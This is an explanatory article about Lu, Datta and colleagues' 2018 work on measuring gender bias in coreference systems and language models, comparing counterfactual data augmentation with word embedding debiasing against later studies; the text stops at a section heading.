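# Anupam Datta and colleagues on gender bias in neural language processing and counterfactual data augmentation

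## How did Datta and his colleagues measure gender bias in language systems?

Software that processes human language learns most of its behaviour from large collections of text, which reflect the habits of the people who wrote them. If writers have mostly put "nurse" with "she" and "engineer" with "he", a system trained on their writing can reproduce the pairing, even for a male nurse or a female engineer. Researchers call this gender bias. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* was an early attempt to measure it in a way that would work across different kinds of language systems. "Neural" refers to neural networks, which are programs made of many simple numerical units whose connections are adjusted during training. Kaiji Lu, Piotr Mardziel, Fangjing Wu, Preetam Amancharla and Anupam Datta wrote the paper while at Carnegie Mellon University. They posted it to the preprint server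 arXiv in July 2018, and Springer published it in 2020 as a chapter of *Logic, Language, and Security*.

Before studying language, Datta worked on privacy and on holding automated systems to account. In an earlier study of gender in online advertising, *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2014, with a shorter journal version in 2015), Datta, Tschantz and Datta sent a thousand simulated web users to the same hundred employment websites. The two halves of the group differed only in the gender on their Google settings page. Google then showed ads for coaching towards "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. Runs two months later were inconclusive (in the closest repeat the ads had all but disappeared), and the researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertisers or some interaction between them had produced the gap. Datta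 and his colleagues applied the same logic in the language paper, changing only the gender in a sentence and attributing any difference in output to that change.

Datta's faculty page at Carnegie Mellon University lists the gender-bias paper beside his research on explaining how neural networks work internally, which dates back to a 2016 method for estimating how much each input contributes to a model's decision. According to Snowflake's staff profile, *Anupam Datta*, he taught at Carnegie Mellon from 2007 to 2022 and was co-founder and chief scientist of TruEra, which sold tools for testing and monitoring models, from 2019 to 2024. The data company Snowflake then acquired TruEra, and Datta now leads AI research there.

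Datta described his motive in a 2021 insideHPC profile of TruEra, *Genesis of a Model Intelligence Platform*. He said that "the training data sets available would absolutely lead to bias in models" and complained that no one was doing anything about it. This is a founder's recollection, and the complaint is too sweeping, because his own ad study cites Latanya Sweeney's earlier finding that searches for names associated with African Americans brought up more ads hinting at an arrest record. He and his colleagues tested the claim about training data in their 2018 paper.

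### Two tasks, three systems

Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a passage about a banker named Victoria Chen, who is also called "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she". A system should group those four expressions into one cluster and leave out the name of the bank. Each expression is a mention, and the earlier mention that a pronoun refers to is its antecedent. Errors in coreference can affect later tasks such as translation. Jurafsky and Martin cite a Spanish newspaper article about a female professor, in which translation software used "he" where the Spanish had omitted the pronoun.

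The other task is language modelling, which means assigning a probability to each possible next word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, the text so far is "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A model should give "blue" and "clear" a fair share of the probability and "refrigerator" almost none.

Systems for both tasks begin by turning each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. "Doctor" and "surgeon" occur near many of the same words, so their embeddings are similar. Embeddings also absorb gender stereotypes this way. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a popular set of embeddings completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and had devised a way to remove the gender component from embeddings.

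Each task has a standard score for ordinary performance. Coreference researchers use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the system finds). Suppose a text contains sixteen true links between mentions, and a system proposes ten links, eight of them correct. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.62, or 62 on the usual hundred-point scale. In practice, researchers average three variants of F1 that count agreement in different ways. For language models, the score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts new text. A perplexity of 83 means that the next word was, on average, as uncertain as a random pick from 83 equally likely words.

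Lu and colleagues ran their test on two coreference systems and one language model. One of the coreference systems came from *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017). It treats every stretch of up to ten words as a possible mention and scores it against earlier stretches. It uses pretrained embeddings, which stay fixed during training. The system reached an F1 of 67.2, the best result for a single system at the time, and Lu and colleagues got the same score with their copy.

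*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mention-Ranking Coreference Models* (Clark and Manning, 2016) describes a different system. For each mention, its network scores every earlier candidate and the option of no antecedent, then picks the highest score. Its embeddings keep changing during training. The published F1 is 65.73, but Lu and colleagues report 69.10 for the untreated system without explaining the difference, so their version may differ slightly from the published one. Both systems learned from the English data of the CoNLL-2012 shared task, a public competition whose training set holds 2,802 documents and about 1.3 million words.

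The language model was a two-layer LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of network that reads text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. Its design, with 1,500 units in each layer, comes from *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014). Lu and colleagues trained it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles rated "Good" or "Featured" that Merity, Xiong and colleagues assembled in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016). The training portion has 600 articles and about 2.1 million words and punctuation marks. The model's perplexity was 83.39. Zaremba and colleagues had reached 78.4 with the same design, but they used a different corpus with a vocabulary less than a third the size, so the higher perplexity doesn't show that Lu and colleagues' model was worse.

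### From matched pairs to a single number

The measure starts from a matched pair, meaning two inputs that differ only in the concept under test. "The doctor ran because he was late" and "The doctor ran because she was late" make such a pair for gender. A system gives each sentence a score, written s, and the gap between the scores is the influence of the pronoun. For a set D of matched pairs (a, b), Lu and colleagues define score bias as the expected difference, that is, the average over all the pairs in D:

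Bₛ(D) = E[ s(a) − s(b) ]

For a collection C of such sets, they first work out the bias of each set, then discard its sign, then average:

Bₛ(C) = E[ |Bₛ(D)| ], over all sets D in C

These formulas don't include any terms specific to pronouns or occupations, so s can be any function that returns a number, and the pairs can come from any concept that an automatic rule can switch. Datta and his colleagues present this generality as the measure's main strength, since one definition covers both coreference and language modelling.

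The second definition is of an intervention c, an automatic rule that turns an input i into its counterpart c(i). The matched pair (i, c(i)) is written i/c, and the set of all the pairs the rule makes from D is written D/c. To measure bias, Lu and colleagues use what they call the naive intervention, written here as g, which swaps every gendered word on a fixed list for its partner, such as "he" for "she", "man" for "woman" and "king" for "queen".

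The third definition brings in work. Take a list T of template sentences with a blank where an occupation goes, put the occupation o into every blank, and pair each sentence with its swapped version:

Dₒ(T) = { t with o in the blank, for every t in T } / g

The occupation bias of o is Bₛ(Dₒ(T)). The templates all start out male, so a positive value means a higher score with "he" and a negative value means a higher score with "she". Aggregate occupation bias, or AOB, is the average absolute value of occupation bias across all occupations. Within one occupation, the differences keep their signs and can cancel. For example, if a system scored "he" higher for a lawyer who is promoted and "she" higher by the same amount for a lawyer who is fired, the measure would show no bias for lawyers.

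Datta and his colleagues used 20 templates for coreference, in which a person with a given occupation does or undergoes something "because he was" in some state. For example, the person ate because he was hungry, cried because he was sad, was promoted because he was hardworking, or was fired because he was lazy. Each sentence mentions only one person, so either "he" or "she" can sensibly refer only to that person. The four templates for the language model are "He is a" and "The man is a", each with and without an initial capital letter. The occupation comes next, and "a" becomes "an" where needed.

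Lu and colleagues picked the occupations by hand. Their list has 65 entries, but "attorney" appears twice, so it covers 64 different occupations, from accountant to writer. The language-model test leaves out the five multi-word occupations, such as "flight attendant". Without duplicates, there are 1,280 matched pairs for each coreference system and 236 for the language model. Every occupation has equal weight in the average, however rare it is in text or in the workforce. The list also includes "fisherman", which is not a gender-neutral word, so some lean towards "he" is to be expected for it.

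In the language-model templates the pronoun comes first and the model's score is for the occupation. The reason is that "he" is more common than "she" in most text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has three times as many sentences beginning "He is a" as "She is a", and that "doctor" is the next word once in a thousand times after each. A test that started from the doctor and looked at the pronoun would find "he" three times as likely, merely because the corpus has more sentences about men. The test that Lu and colleagues use finds no difference. Bayes' rule gives the general relation for an occupation o:

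ln P(o | he) − ln P(o | she) = ln [ P(he | o) / P(she | o) ] − ln [ P(he) / P(she) ]

The last term is the overall surplus of "he", and putting the pronoun in the prefix subtracts it.

The scores in the paper's example are natural logarithms of probabilities, so they are negative, and a score closer to zero means a more likely word.

| Occupation | After "He is a" | After "She is a" | Difference |
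|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | −9.72 | −9.77 | +0.05 |
| nurse | −8.99 | −8.97 | −0.02 |

"Doctor" is slightly likelier after "he" and "nurse" slightly likelier after "she". ("Nurse" is also about twice as likely as "doctor" after either pronoun, but this rightly doesn't affect the measure.) For these two occupations, the average of the absolute values is (0.05 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.035. With the signs kept, the average is (0.05 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.015, less than half, because the two stereotypes partly cancel. If the figure for "nurse" were −0.05, the signed average would be zero even though the model had a stereotype about both occupations. Taking absolute values prevents this, but the average then doesn't show the direction of the bias.

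### The untreated systems

Before any attempt at a remedy, all three systems showed bias.

| System | Task | Ordinary performance | AOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | coreference | F1 67.20 | 3.00 |
| Clark and Manning | coreference | F1 69.10 | 2.95 |
| Two-layer LSTM | language modelling | perplexity 83.39 | 0.054 |

The language model's figure of 0.054 is the easiest to interpret. It is a difference between natural logarithms, which corresponds to a ratio of e^0.054, or about 1.055, so a typical occupation word is about 5.5% more probable after one gender than after the other. For example, a word with a probability of 60 in a million after "She is a" would have a probability of about 63 in a million after "He is a". This association is faint, and noticing it would take a great many generated sentences.

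The meaning of a 3.00 gap between coreference scores depends on how a system uses them. In Lee and colleagues' system, the score for a link is the sum of three parts: one for each of the two expressions being a mention, and one for how well they match. No link has a fixed score of 0. The system converts these scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The odds of a link against no link are therefore e to the power of the link's score, so a gap of 3.00 multiplies those odds by e³, or about 20.

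A 3-point gap between scores may or may not change the system's output. Suppose the occupation is the only candidate antecedent. If the link scores −1.5 with "she" and +1.5 with "he", its probability rises from 18% to 82%, and the system links the man to the job but not the woman. If the scores are 5 and 8, the probability rises from 99.3% to 99.97%, and the system makes the link with both pronouns. An average gap doesn't show which situation is more common.

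The scores from Clark and Manning's system can't even be converted to odds. The most accurate version of the system is trained with a margin, so a wrong candidate brings no penalty once the right one outscores it by at least 1. A gap of 2.95 is nearly three times that margin, which suggests that it is not trivial. But a separate network that also takes the pronoun as input produces the score for "no antecedent", so that score can also change between "he" and "she". AOB does not include that change.

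Lu and colleagues plotted the bias in Lee and colleagues' system for each occupation and found that it followed familiar gender stereotypes. The values were strongly negative (a higher score with "she") for nurse, therapist and flight attendant, and strongly positive for banker, engineer and scientist.

The other coreference system, Clark and Manning's, shows a rather different pattern, with nearly all the bias running towards "he". The paper also gives this system's average with signs kept, which is +2.74, very close to the 2.95 without them. The small gap implies that occupations leaning towards "she" account for only about 0.1 of the 2.95. Most of the AOB here is thus a general tilt towards "he" across occupations, which is a different bias from treating nurses as women and engineers as men. AOB combines the two. The language-model test subtracts the general surplus of "he", but the coreference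 test does not.

Lu and colleagues also tracked AOB during training for Lee and colleagues' system and the language model. In both, bias rose as the training error fell. This is consistent with Datta's remark about training data, because the associations are in the text and a model that reproduces them fits the text better.

AOB does not count mistakes. At about the same time, two other groups independently built coreference tests that measure a system's decisions. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), Rachel Rudinger and colleagues put two people in each sentence, changed only the pronoun, and recorded which person the system linked it to. They found that the bias correlated with employment statistics for the occupations, a correlation that Lu and colleagues did not check for. The WinoBias test of Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) also scores a system on the links it makes. The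 templates of Lu and colleagues have only one person in each sentence, so they cannot reveal the most damaging kind of error, which is linking a pronoun to the wrong person. Whether such an error causes harm depends on what a translation or search product does with the link.

Later studies give some reason for caution about internal measures of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), compared a common measure of bias in word embeddings with the behaviour of finished applications and found that the two usually do not correlate. A re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), used the same words for both kinds of measure and found that embedding measures are reliable in some settings but not in others. AOB takes its scores from the complete system,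 a step closer to the output than the embeddings, so these results apply to it only by analogy.

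## Does gender-swapped training data work better than debiased word embeddings?

Lu and colleagues compared two ways of reducing the bias they had measured. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), their own proposal, adds a gender-swapped copy of the training text. Word embedding debiasing (WED) removes gender from the embeddings of words such as "nurse" and leaves the text unchanged. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues introduced WED in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). CDA performed better overall, mostly because it reduced accuracy less. WED sometimes reduced bias as much as CDA, or more.

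### A mirrored copy of the training text

Training data for a task consist of pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y is the right answer. Given an intervention c, the augmented version of a dataset D is

D/c = D ∪ { (c(x), y), for every (x, y) in D }

The symbol ∪ joins the two sets into one. The rule changes the text but keeps the answer. For example, the sentence "The nurse said that she was tired" has a label stating that words 1 and 2 refer to the same person as word 5. The swap produces "The nurse said that he was tired" and leaves the label unchanged. The system trains on both sentences, so training now penalizes it equally for failing to link "he" or "she" to the nurse. A language model needs no separate labels because the right answer is the next word. It trains on "nurse" after both "She is a" and "He is a".

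Adding a gender-swapped copy of the corpus breaks the link between gender and occupation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original corpus puts "nurse" with "she" 90 times and with "he" 10 times. The swapped copy has 10 and 90, so the combined corpus has 100 of each. The same happens for every occupation, whatever the original ratio, because each "she" in one half has a matching "he" in the other. A network can then no longer reduce its training error by guessing the occupation from the gender. Pretrained embeddings can still introduce some bias, since they come from other text that nobody has swapped.

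The naive intervention, which swaps every listed word, makes mistakes. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", and "Queen Elizabeth" would become "King Elizabeth". The grammar intervention therefore adds two checks. When it finds a gendered word, it first looks at whether the word belongs to a cluster that contains a proper noun, and if so leaves the word alone. Otherwise it swaps the word, using the part-of-speech tag to decide between "him" and "his". In an example from Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, "her teacher was proud of her" correctly becomes "his teacher was proud of him". (They also criticised the exemption for named people, because it can strengthen some of the associations that CDA should weaken.)

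The check for proper nouns requires knowing which words refer to the same person. The labels in the coreference corpus provide this information. WikiText-2 has no such labels, and Lu and colleagues do not explain what they used instead.

### Taking gender out of the embeddings

WED treats each embedding as an arrow in a space of, typically, 300 dimensions. Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair. The ten differences point in roughly similar directions, and principal component analysis (a standard way of finding the direction in which data vary most) gives a single gender direction, g. Any word's embedding w then splits into a part along g and a remainder:

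w = (w · g) g + w⊥

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For embeddings of length 1, this sum measures how similar the two words are.

For words that should be neutral, the method then deletes the part of the vector along g and rescales the remainder to length 1. For pairs such as "woman" and "man", it gives both words the same remainder and places them at equal distances on opposite sides of the neutral point. Every neutral word is then equally similar to both words in the pair.

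Here is an invented example with three dimensions, the first of which is the gender direction.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | (0, 0.68, 0.73) |
| woman | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | (0.47, 0.88, 0) |
| man | (−0.28, 0.96, 0) | (−0.47, 0.88, 0) |

"Nurse" starts with a similarity of 0.77 to "woman" and 0.44 to "man". Afterwards both figures are 0.60.

The timing of word embedding debiasing (WED) matters when a system adjusts its embeddings during training. Lee and colleagues' coreference system keeps its embeddings fixed, so WED comes before training and the rest of the network learns to work with the edited embeddings. Clark and Manning's system starts with pretrained embeddings and then changes them, so training can reintroduce gender bias if WED comes first. Applying WED after training avoids this, but by then the other layers have adapted to the unedited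 embeddings. The language model learns its embeddings from scratch, so WED can only come after training.

### Bias and accuracy after treatment

CDA in this table uses the grammar intervention except where labeled "naive". Performance means F1 for the coreference systems and perplexity (lower is better) for the language model. AOB is aggregate occupation bias.

| System | Treatment | Performance | AOB | Change in AOB |
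|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | none | 67.20 | 3.00 | |
| | CDA | 67.40 | 1.03 | −66% |
| | WED | 67.10 | 2.03 | −32% |
| | CDA + WED | 67.10 | 0.51 | −83% |
| Clark and Manning | none | 69.10 | 2.95 | |
| | WED before training | 68.82 | 2.50 | −15% |
| | WED after training | 66.04 | 0.90 | −69% |
| | WED before and after | 66.54 | 1.38 | −53% |
| | CDA | 69.02 | 0.93 | −68% |
| | CDA + WED before | 68.50 | 0.72 | −75% |
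| | CDA + WED after | 66.12 | 2.03 | −31% |
| | CDA + WED before and after | 65.88 | 2.89 | −2% |
| Language model | none | 83.39 | 0.054 | |
| | WED after training | 1128.15 | 0.015 | −72% |
| | CDA | 84.03 | 0.029 | −46% |
| | CDA (naive) | 83.63 | 0.008 | −85% |

In Lee and colleagues' coreference system, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and word embedding debiasing (WED) both reduced bias with almost no loss of accuracy, and CDA reduced it about twice as much. The typical gap in odds between the pronouns shrank from a factor of about 20 to nearly 8 after WED, just under 3 after CDA and about 1.7 after both. The methods probably combine well because CDA balances the coreference corpus while WED edits embeddings learned from other text.

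In Clark and Manning's system, WED before training removed only 15% of the bias. Lu and colleagues concluded that training had restored the gender associations, because applying WED again afterwards lowered AOB from 2.50 to 1.38. Applying WED only after training removed much more of the bias than applying it only before, but lowered F1 by 3 points.

Combining CDA with WED after training increased AOB from 0.93 to 2.03, and applying WED both before and after training increased it to 2.89. The signed averages were −2.03 and −2.89. They could match AOB in size only if practically every value had the same sign, so nearly all the occupations, including engineers and bankers, now scored higher with "she". Lu and colleagues call this overcorrection but don't offer a mechanism.

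CDA alone reduced the measured bias by 68%, but stereotypes about particular jobs may have shrunk by much less, or not at all. The signed average fell from +2.74 to +0.07, so CDA removed the general tilt towards "he". The remaining bias of 0.93 is split almost evenly between occupations that lean towards "he" and occupations that lean towards "she", and the second group had contributed only about 0.1 before CDA. A plot of each occupation would show whether the stereotypes shrank, but the paper has one only for the other two systems. In Lee and colleagues' system, the plot does show weaker stereotypes after CDA.

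WED cut the language model's AOB by 72% but raised its perplexity from 83 to 1,128, which means that the probability it gave to the correct next word fell, on average, by a factor of about 13.5. Some of the drop in bias may be a by-product of this worse performance, because a model that makes poor use of context will also make less use of the pronoun.

Datta and his colleagues write in their abstract that "CDA outperforms WED, drastically so when word embeddings are trained". This is right if accuracy counts, since CDA's main advantage is that the system still works afterward. On bias alone, WED applied after training did about as well as grammar CDA in Clark and Manning's system (0.90 against 0.93) and better in the language model (0.015 against 0.029).

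Even the accuracy result applies to only one way of editing embeddings, and gentler ways exist. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, penalised the gender component during training, so that the other layers could adapt as it shrank. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 67.7 to at most 69.6, though the reduction in bias was modest and uneven. Editing can also work after training. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, then repeatedly found a gender direction in its embeddings and removed it from every word. Three rounds greatly reduced bias on a sentence-similarity test and barely changed perplexity.

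The rescaling step in WED might explain the difference. The embeddings that Bolukbasi and colleagues edited already had length 1, so rescaling changed them little. A language model's embeddings usually vary in length, so if Lu and colleagues kept this step, it would have altered nearly the whole vocabulary.

### Bias during training, and the limits of the test

CDA also limited the growth of bias during training. With the naive version, the language model's bias stayed close to zero after an early rise. Van der Wal and colleagues later saw similar growth in their untreated model, where the gender component of occupation words increased fastest in the first half of the first pass through the data and levelled off over the last 20 of 40 passes.

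The naive version's 85% reduction is the largest in the table and the least surprising, because the same swap produces both the extra training text and the test pairs. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect it to neutralise the measured bias completely. The grammar version doesn't swap gendered words that refer to named people, and Wikipedia has many sentences about named people and their jobs. This probably explains much of the gap between the grammar version's 46% reduction and the naive version's 85%.

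Naive CDA also gave a slightly better perplexity than grammar CDA, even though its sentences are less grammatical. Lu and colleagues attribute this to chance in a small dataset, where only about 7,579 of 36,718 sentences contain a gendered word. Chance could also produce other small differences in the table, and they give only one figure for each configuration, with no spread over repeated training runs. The drop from 3.00 to 1.03 is probably too large to be chance, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.93 is too small to support a ranking.

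### The same idea, with a different test

Zhao and colleagues published gender swapping for coreference in April 2018, three months before Lu, Datta and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon released their paper. Zhao's group wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, they were "the first to propose data augmentation based on gender swapping". Lu, Datta and colleagues cite them and describe the two discoveries as independent. They also gave a definition that works for any intervention, extended the method to language modelling and named it counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

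Later papers credit different groups with CDA. Hall Maudslay and colleagues attribute it to the Carnegie Mellon group, as does *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025), a study of Maltese language models. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) cites Zhao's team.

The two versions treat names differently. Zhao and colleagues replaced every name with a code before swapping, so "John went to his house" became "E1 went to her house". This also swaps pronouns that refer to named people, which the grammar intervention leaves unchanged. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) objects that real text contains names, so a system can still encounter their gender associations when it is used.

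The WinoBias test of Zhao and colleagues is a check on AOB because it scores decisions. It has 3,160 sentences and covers 40 occupations, classed as stereotypically male or female using US labour statistics. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation, as in "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake". Here "she" refers to the secretary, which fits the stereotype. Changing "she" to "he" leaves the answer the same but goes against the stereotype. Bias is the difference in F1 between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that go against it. Grammar is enough to identify the right person in the easier half of the test, but the harder half requires knowledge of the world.

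Zhao and colleagues tested their remedies on Lee and colleagues' system. Combining coded names, debiased embeddings and gender-swapped data cut the gap on the harder sentences from 27.2 points to 2.1, while F1 on ordinary text fell only from 67.2 to 66.5. The average score on the harder sentences stayed at 61.3. Because the system relied less on the stereotype, its score fell from 74.9 to 62.4 where the stereotype gave the right answer and rose from 47.7 to 60.3 where it gave the wrong one.

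WinoBias sentences are deliberately hard, and bias matters less when a text offers other clues. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary documents, the F1 of a system trained on coded names but not on swapped data fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, published the same month by Rudinger and colleagues, likewise reported that Clark and Manning's system made most decisions the same way when the pronoun's gender changed. That system resolved 13% of the male–female pairs differently, compared with 68% for an older system built from hand-written rules. Rudinger and colleagues did not test a remedy.

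Newer models still show gaps on WinoBias. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight language models and found differences in accuracy of 6.7 to 29.2 points on error-free prompts. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that the WinoBias sentences are artificial and that recent models may have seen them in training, so these figures need some caution.

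WinoBias also allows a direct comparison of the two methods. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (Dawkins, 2021) repeats the comparison on a 2018 successor to Lee and colleagues' 2017 system. The successor adds contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding sentence, and Dawkins left those unedited. The table gives the gap in F1 points, which for the 2017 system is measured on the harder sentences. All the treated versions of the 2017 system also used coded names, which alone reduced its gap to 21.3.

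| System | Untreated | Debiased embeddings | Swapped data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2017 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1.1 |
| 2018 successor | 29.0 | 7.4 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

On WinoBias, which scores a model's coreference decisions, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) and word embedding debiasing (WED) work about equally well, and combining them works better than using either alone. CDA's twofold advantage over WED on aggregate occupation bias does not carry over to WinoBias.

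Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, report that data augmentation cut the successor's gap from 29.6 to 1.0, much further than Dawkins did with swapping alone. But the 1.0 probably also comes from combining swapping with coded names and debiased embeddings, because their WinoBias scores for the 2017 system with "data augmentation" are identical to the 2018 scores for all three together.

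Dawkins did find a clear difference on indirect bias, meaning gender associations among words that are not themselves gendered. The test sentences have no gendered words, as in "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", and the systems were more accurate when the person described by a stereotypically feminine adjective had a stereotypically female job. The gap in accuracy was 17.4 points without treatment, 14.3 with debiased embeddings and 6.4 with swapped data. It grew to 27.0 with both together, the best combination on WinoBias.

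## What goes wrong when gendered words are swapped by rule?

A rule that swaps "he" and "she" misses much of the gender in a text. First names also signal gender, as do neutral words that often appear near gendered ones. In many languages, adjectives and verbs change with gender too. Hall Maudslay and colleagues studied names and neutral words in 2019. They rebuilt CDA and WED and applied them to two large English corpora, Wikipedia and the news collection Gigaword. They tested the word embeddings themselves, rather than finished systems as Lu and colleagues had done.

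### Named people and duplicated text

Hall Maudslay and colleagues object to the grammar intervention's exemption for named people, giving the example "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive". Because "he" refers to Tom, it stays unchanged in the copy, so the augmented corpus pairs "he" with "executive" twice, with no "she" to offset it.

Doubling a corpus doesn't by itself change its gender balance. Suppose a corpus mentions 80 male and 20 female executives, all by name. Because named people are exempt from the swap, augmentation makes that 160 and 40, which is still four to one. The balance gets worse only if the unnamed executives are mostly women. If all 80 men have names and none of the 20 women do, the copy keeps the men and turns the women into men, so the total becomes 180 men and 20 women. When the unnamed executives aren't mostly women, the exemption leaves some of the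 bias untreated but doesn't add to it.

The group's remedy, the names intervention, swaps first names as well. It uses US Social Security records, which show how many men and women have each name, to pair each male name with a female name that is about as common and about as strongly tied to one gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair "John" with "Taylor", and a male Taylor would then become John, with no change of gender. Matching on gender alone could pair "James" with the rare "Sybil", which would then appear mostly in contexts where "James" used to appear. The researchers therefore plotted each name by its male and female counts and used an algorithm to find the closest overall pairing between the 2,500 most common male names and the 2,500 most common female ones. A separate program decides whether a word such as "Rose" or "Mark" is a name in a given sentence. Because names are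 swapped too, the rule can swap pronouns everywhere without working out whom they refer to.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also object to duplicating the text. Duplication makes almost every word occur an even number of times and leaves the vocabulary too small for the length of the text, whereas methods for learning embeddings assume natural word statistics. Their alternative, counterfactual data substitution (CDS), replaces each document with its gender-swapped version with a probability of 0.5. Swapping whole documents keeps the pronouns consistent, and training is faster because the corpus stays the same size. However, the genders balance only on average, so a word that occurs in a single document keeps whatever gender association it has there, whether or not that document was swapped.

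It is unclear whether duplication does any harm, and *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* points out that nobody had tested the assumption that it does. CDS scored better than CDA in 80% of the comparisons on direct bias (excluding one test where the two were indistinguishable), but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

### Direct bias

Direct bias is the association between neutral words and explicitly gendered ones. The group measured it with a word association test. One version takes eight maths words, such as "algebra", and eight art words, such as "poetry", and checks whether the maths words are closer to "he" and "brother" and the art words closer to "she" and "sister". A score of 0 means no difference, and a negative score means the associations run opposite to the stereotype.

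| Treatment | Gigaword | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| CDA (naive) | 0.67 | 1.58 |
| CDA (grammar) | 1.16 | 1.52 |
| CDA with names | −0.49 | 1.06 |
| CDS with names | −0.19 | 1.05 |
| WED, one gender direction | −0.73 | 1.28 |
| WED, two gender directions | −0.73 | 1.05 |
| WED, two directions, with names | 0.30 | −0.46 |

Swapping names made counterfactual data augmentation much more effective on both corpora. The grammar intervention did worse than the naive one on Gigaword and barely better on Wikipedia.

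WED's score of −0.73 is farther from zero than naive CDA's 0.67, but the main significance test detects only bias in the stereotyped direction, so it does not flag −0.73. The scores are also noisy, with only eight words on each side. The test divides the gap between the two groups of words by the spread of the associations, so a treatment that shrank every association by the same proportion would leave the score unchanged. That may be why naive CDA seems to do so little on Wikipedia.

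Across all the tests, Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that WED reduced direct bias slightly more than CDA. It also helped on a test of how strongly male first names are associated with careers and female ones with family, although its word list contained no names. On Gigaword, that score fell from 1.74 to 1.15 with WED but was 1.79 with naive CDA. These results do not support the 2018 ranking of CDA over WED.

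A good treatment should remove "woman is to housewife as man is to shopkeeper" but keep "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece". On 506 legitimate analogies, untreated embeddings were wrong 9.3% of the time on Gigaword and 8.7% on Wikipedia. The best version of WED was wrong 27.1% and 18.8% of the time, while CDA was slightly more accurate than no treatment. WED therefore seems to remove gender information that a system needs. The damage was narrow, however, and nothing like the collapse of the language model in the 2018 paper. WED embeddings matched human judgements of word similarity about as well as untreated ones, and with two gender directions they made a classifier of film reviews slightly more accurate.

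### Bias among neutral words

Indirect bias is harder to remove. After WED, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which have the same stereotype. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that this follows almost from the definition of the method. With g as the gender direction, the similarity of two words w and v splits into two terms:

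w · v = (w · g)(v · g) + w⊥ · v⊥

WED deletes the first term, which is usually small. For example, if "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a gender component of 0.2, their similarity falls by only 0.04, apart from a minor effect of rescaling. Words that clustered together before will mostly still cluster together.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embeddings and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched gender for 99.9% of the words before word embedding debiasing (WED) and 92.5% after it. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 98.25% before WED and 88.88% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. In practice, a résumé-screening program could learn to favour men from stereotyped words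 even if it is never given an applicant's gender.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem because the strongest female-leaning words on the list include "bra" and "breastfeeding", which would be close together in any sensible embedding. Hall Maudslay and colleagues similarly point out that "engineer" and "car" both lean male but also belong together for reasons unrelated to gender.

Ordinary CDA did not solve the problem either. With CDS and the names intervention, a measure of how cleanly the biased words cluster by gender fell by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia, or 49% on average. Adding the same names to WED reduced it by only 11% and 1%, so the longer word list can't be the whole explanation. A classifier could still recover the original gender leaning of 88.9% of the words on Wikipedia. (This nearly matches Gonen and Goldberg's figure for WED only by coincidence, since the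 embeddings and the words differ.) But in Dawkins's test of finished coreference systems, swapping cut indirect bias by more than half. Associations that survive in the embeddings may thus matter less once a system has trained on swapped examples.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues concluded that gender bias "is not linear in embedding space", meaning that no single direction or flat subspace captures it. Vargas and Cotterell, who was also an author of the earlier paper, tested this in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) with a version of WED that can also remove curved patterns. It did no better than the original on direct or indirect bias. WED's failure on indirect bias is therefore probably due less to its being linear than to its target, the similarity between neutral words and gendered ones.

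### The limits of word lists

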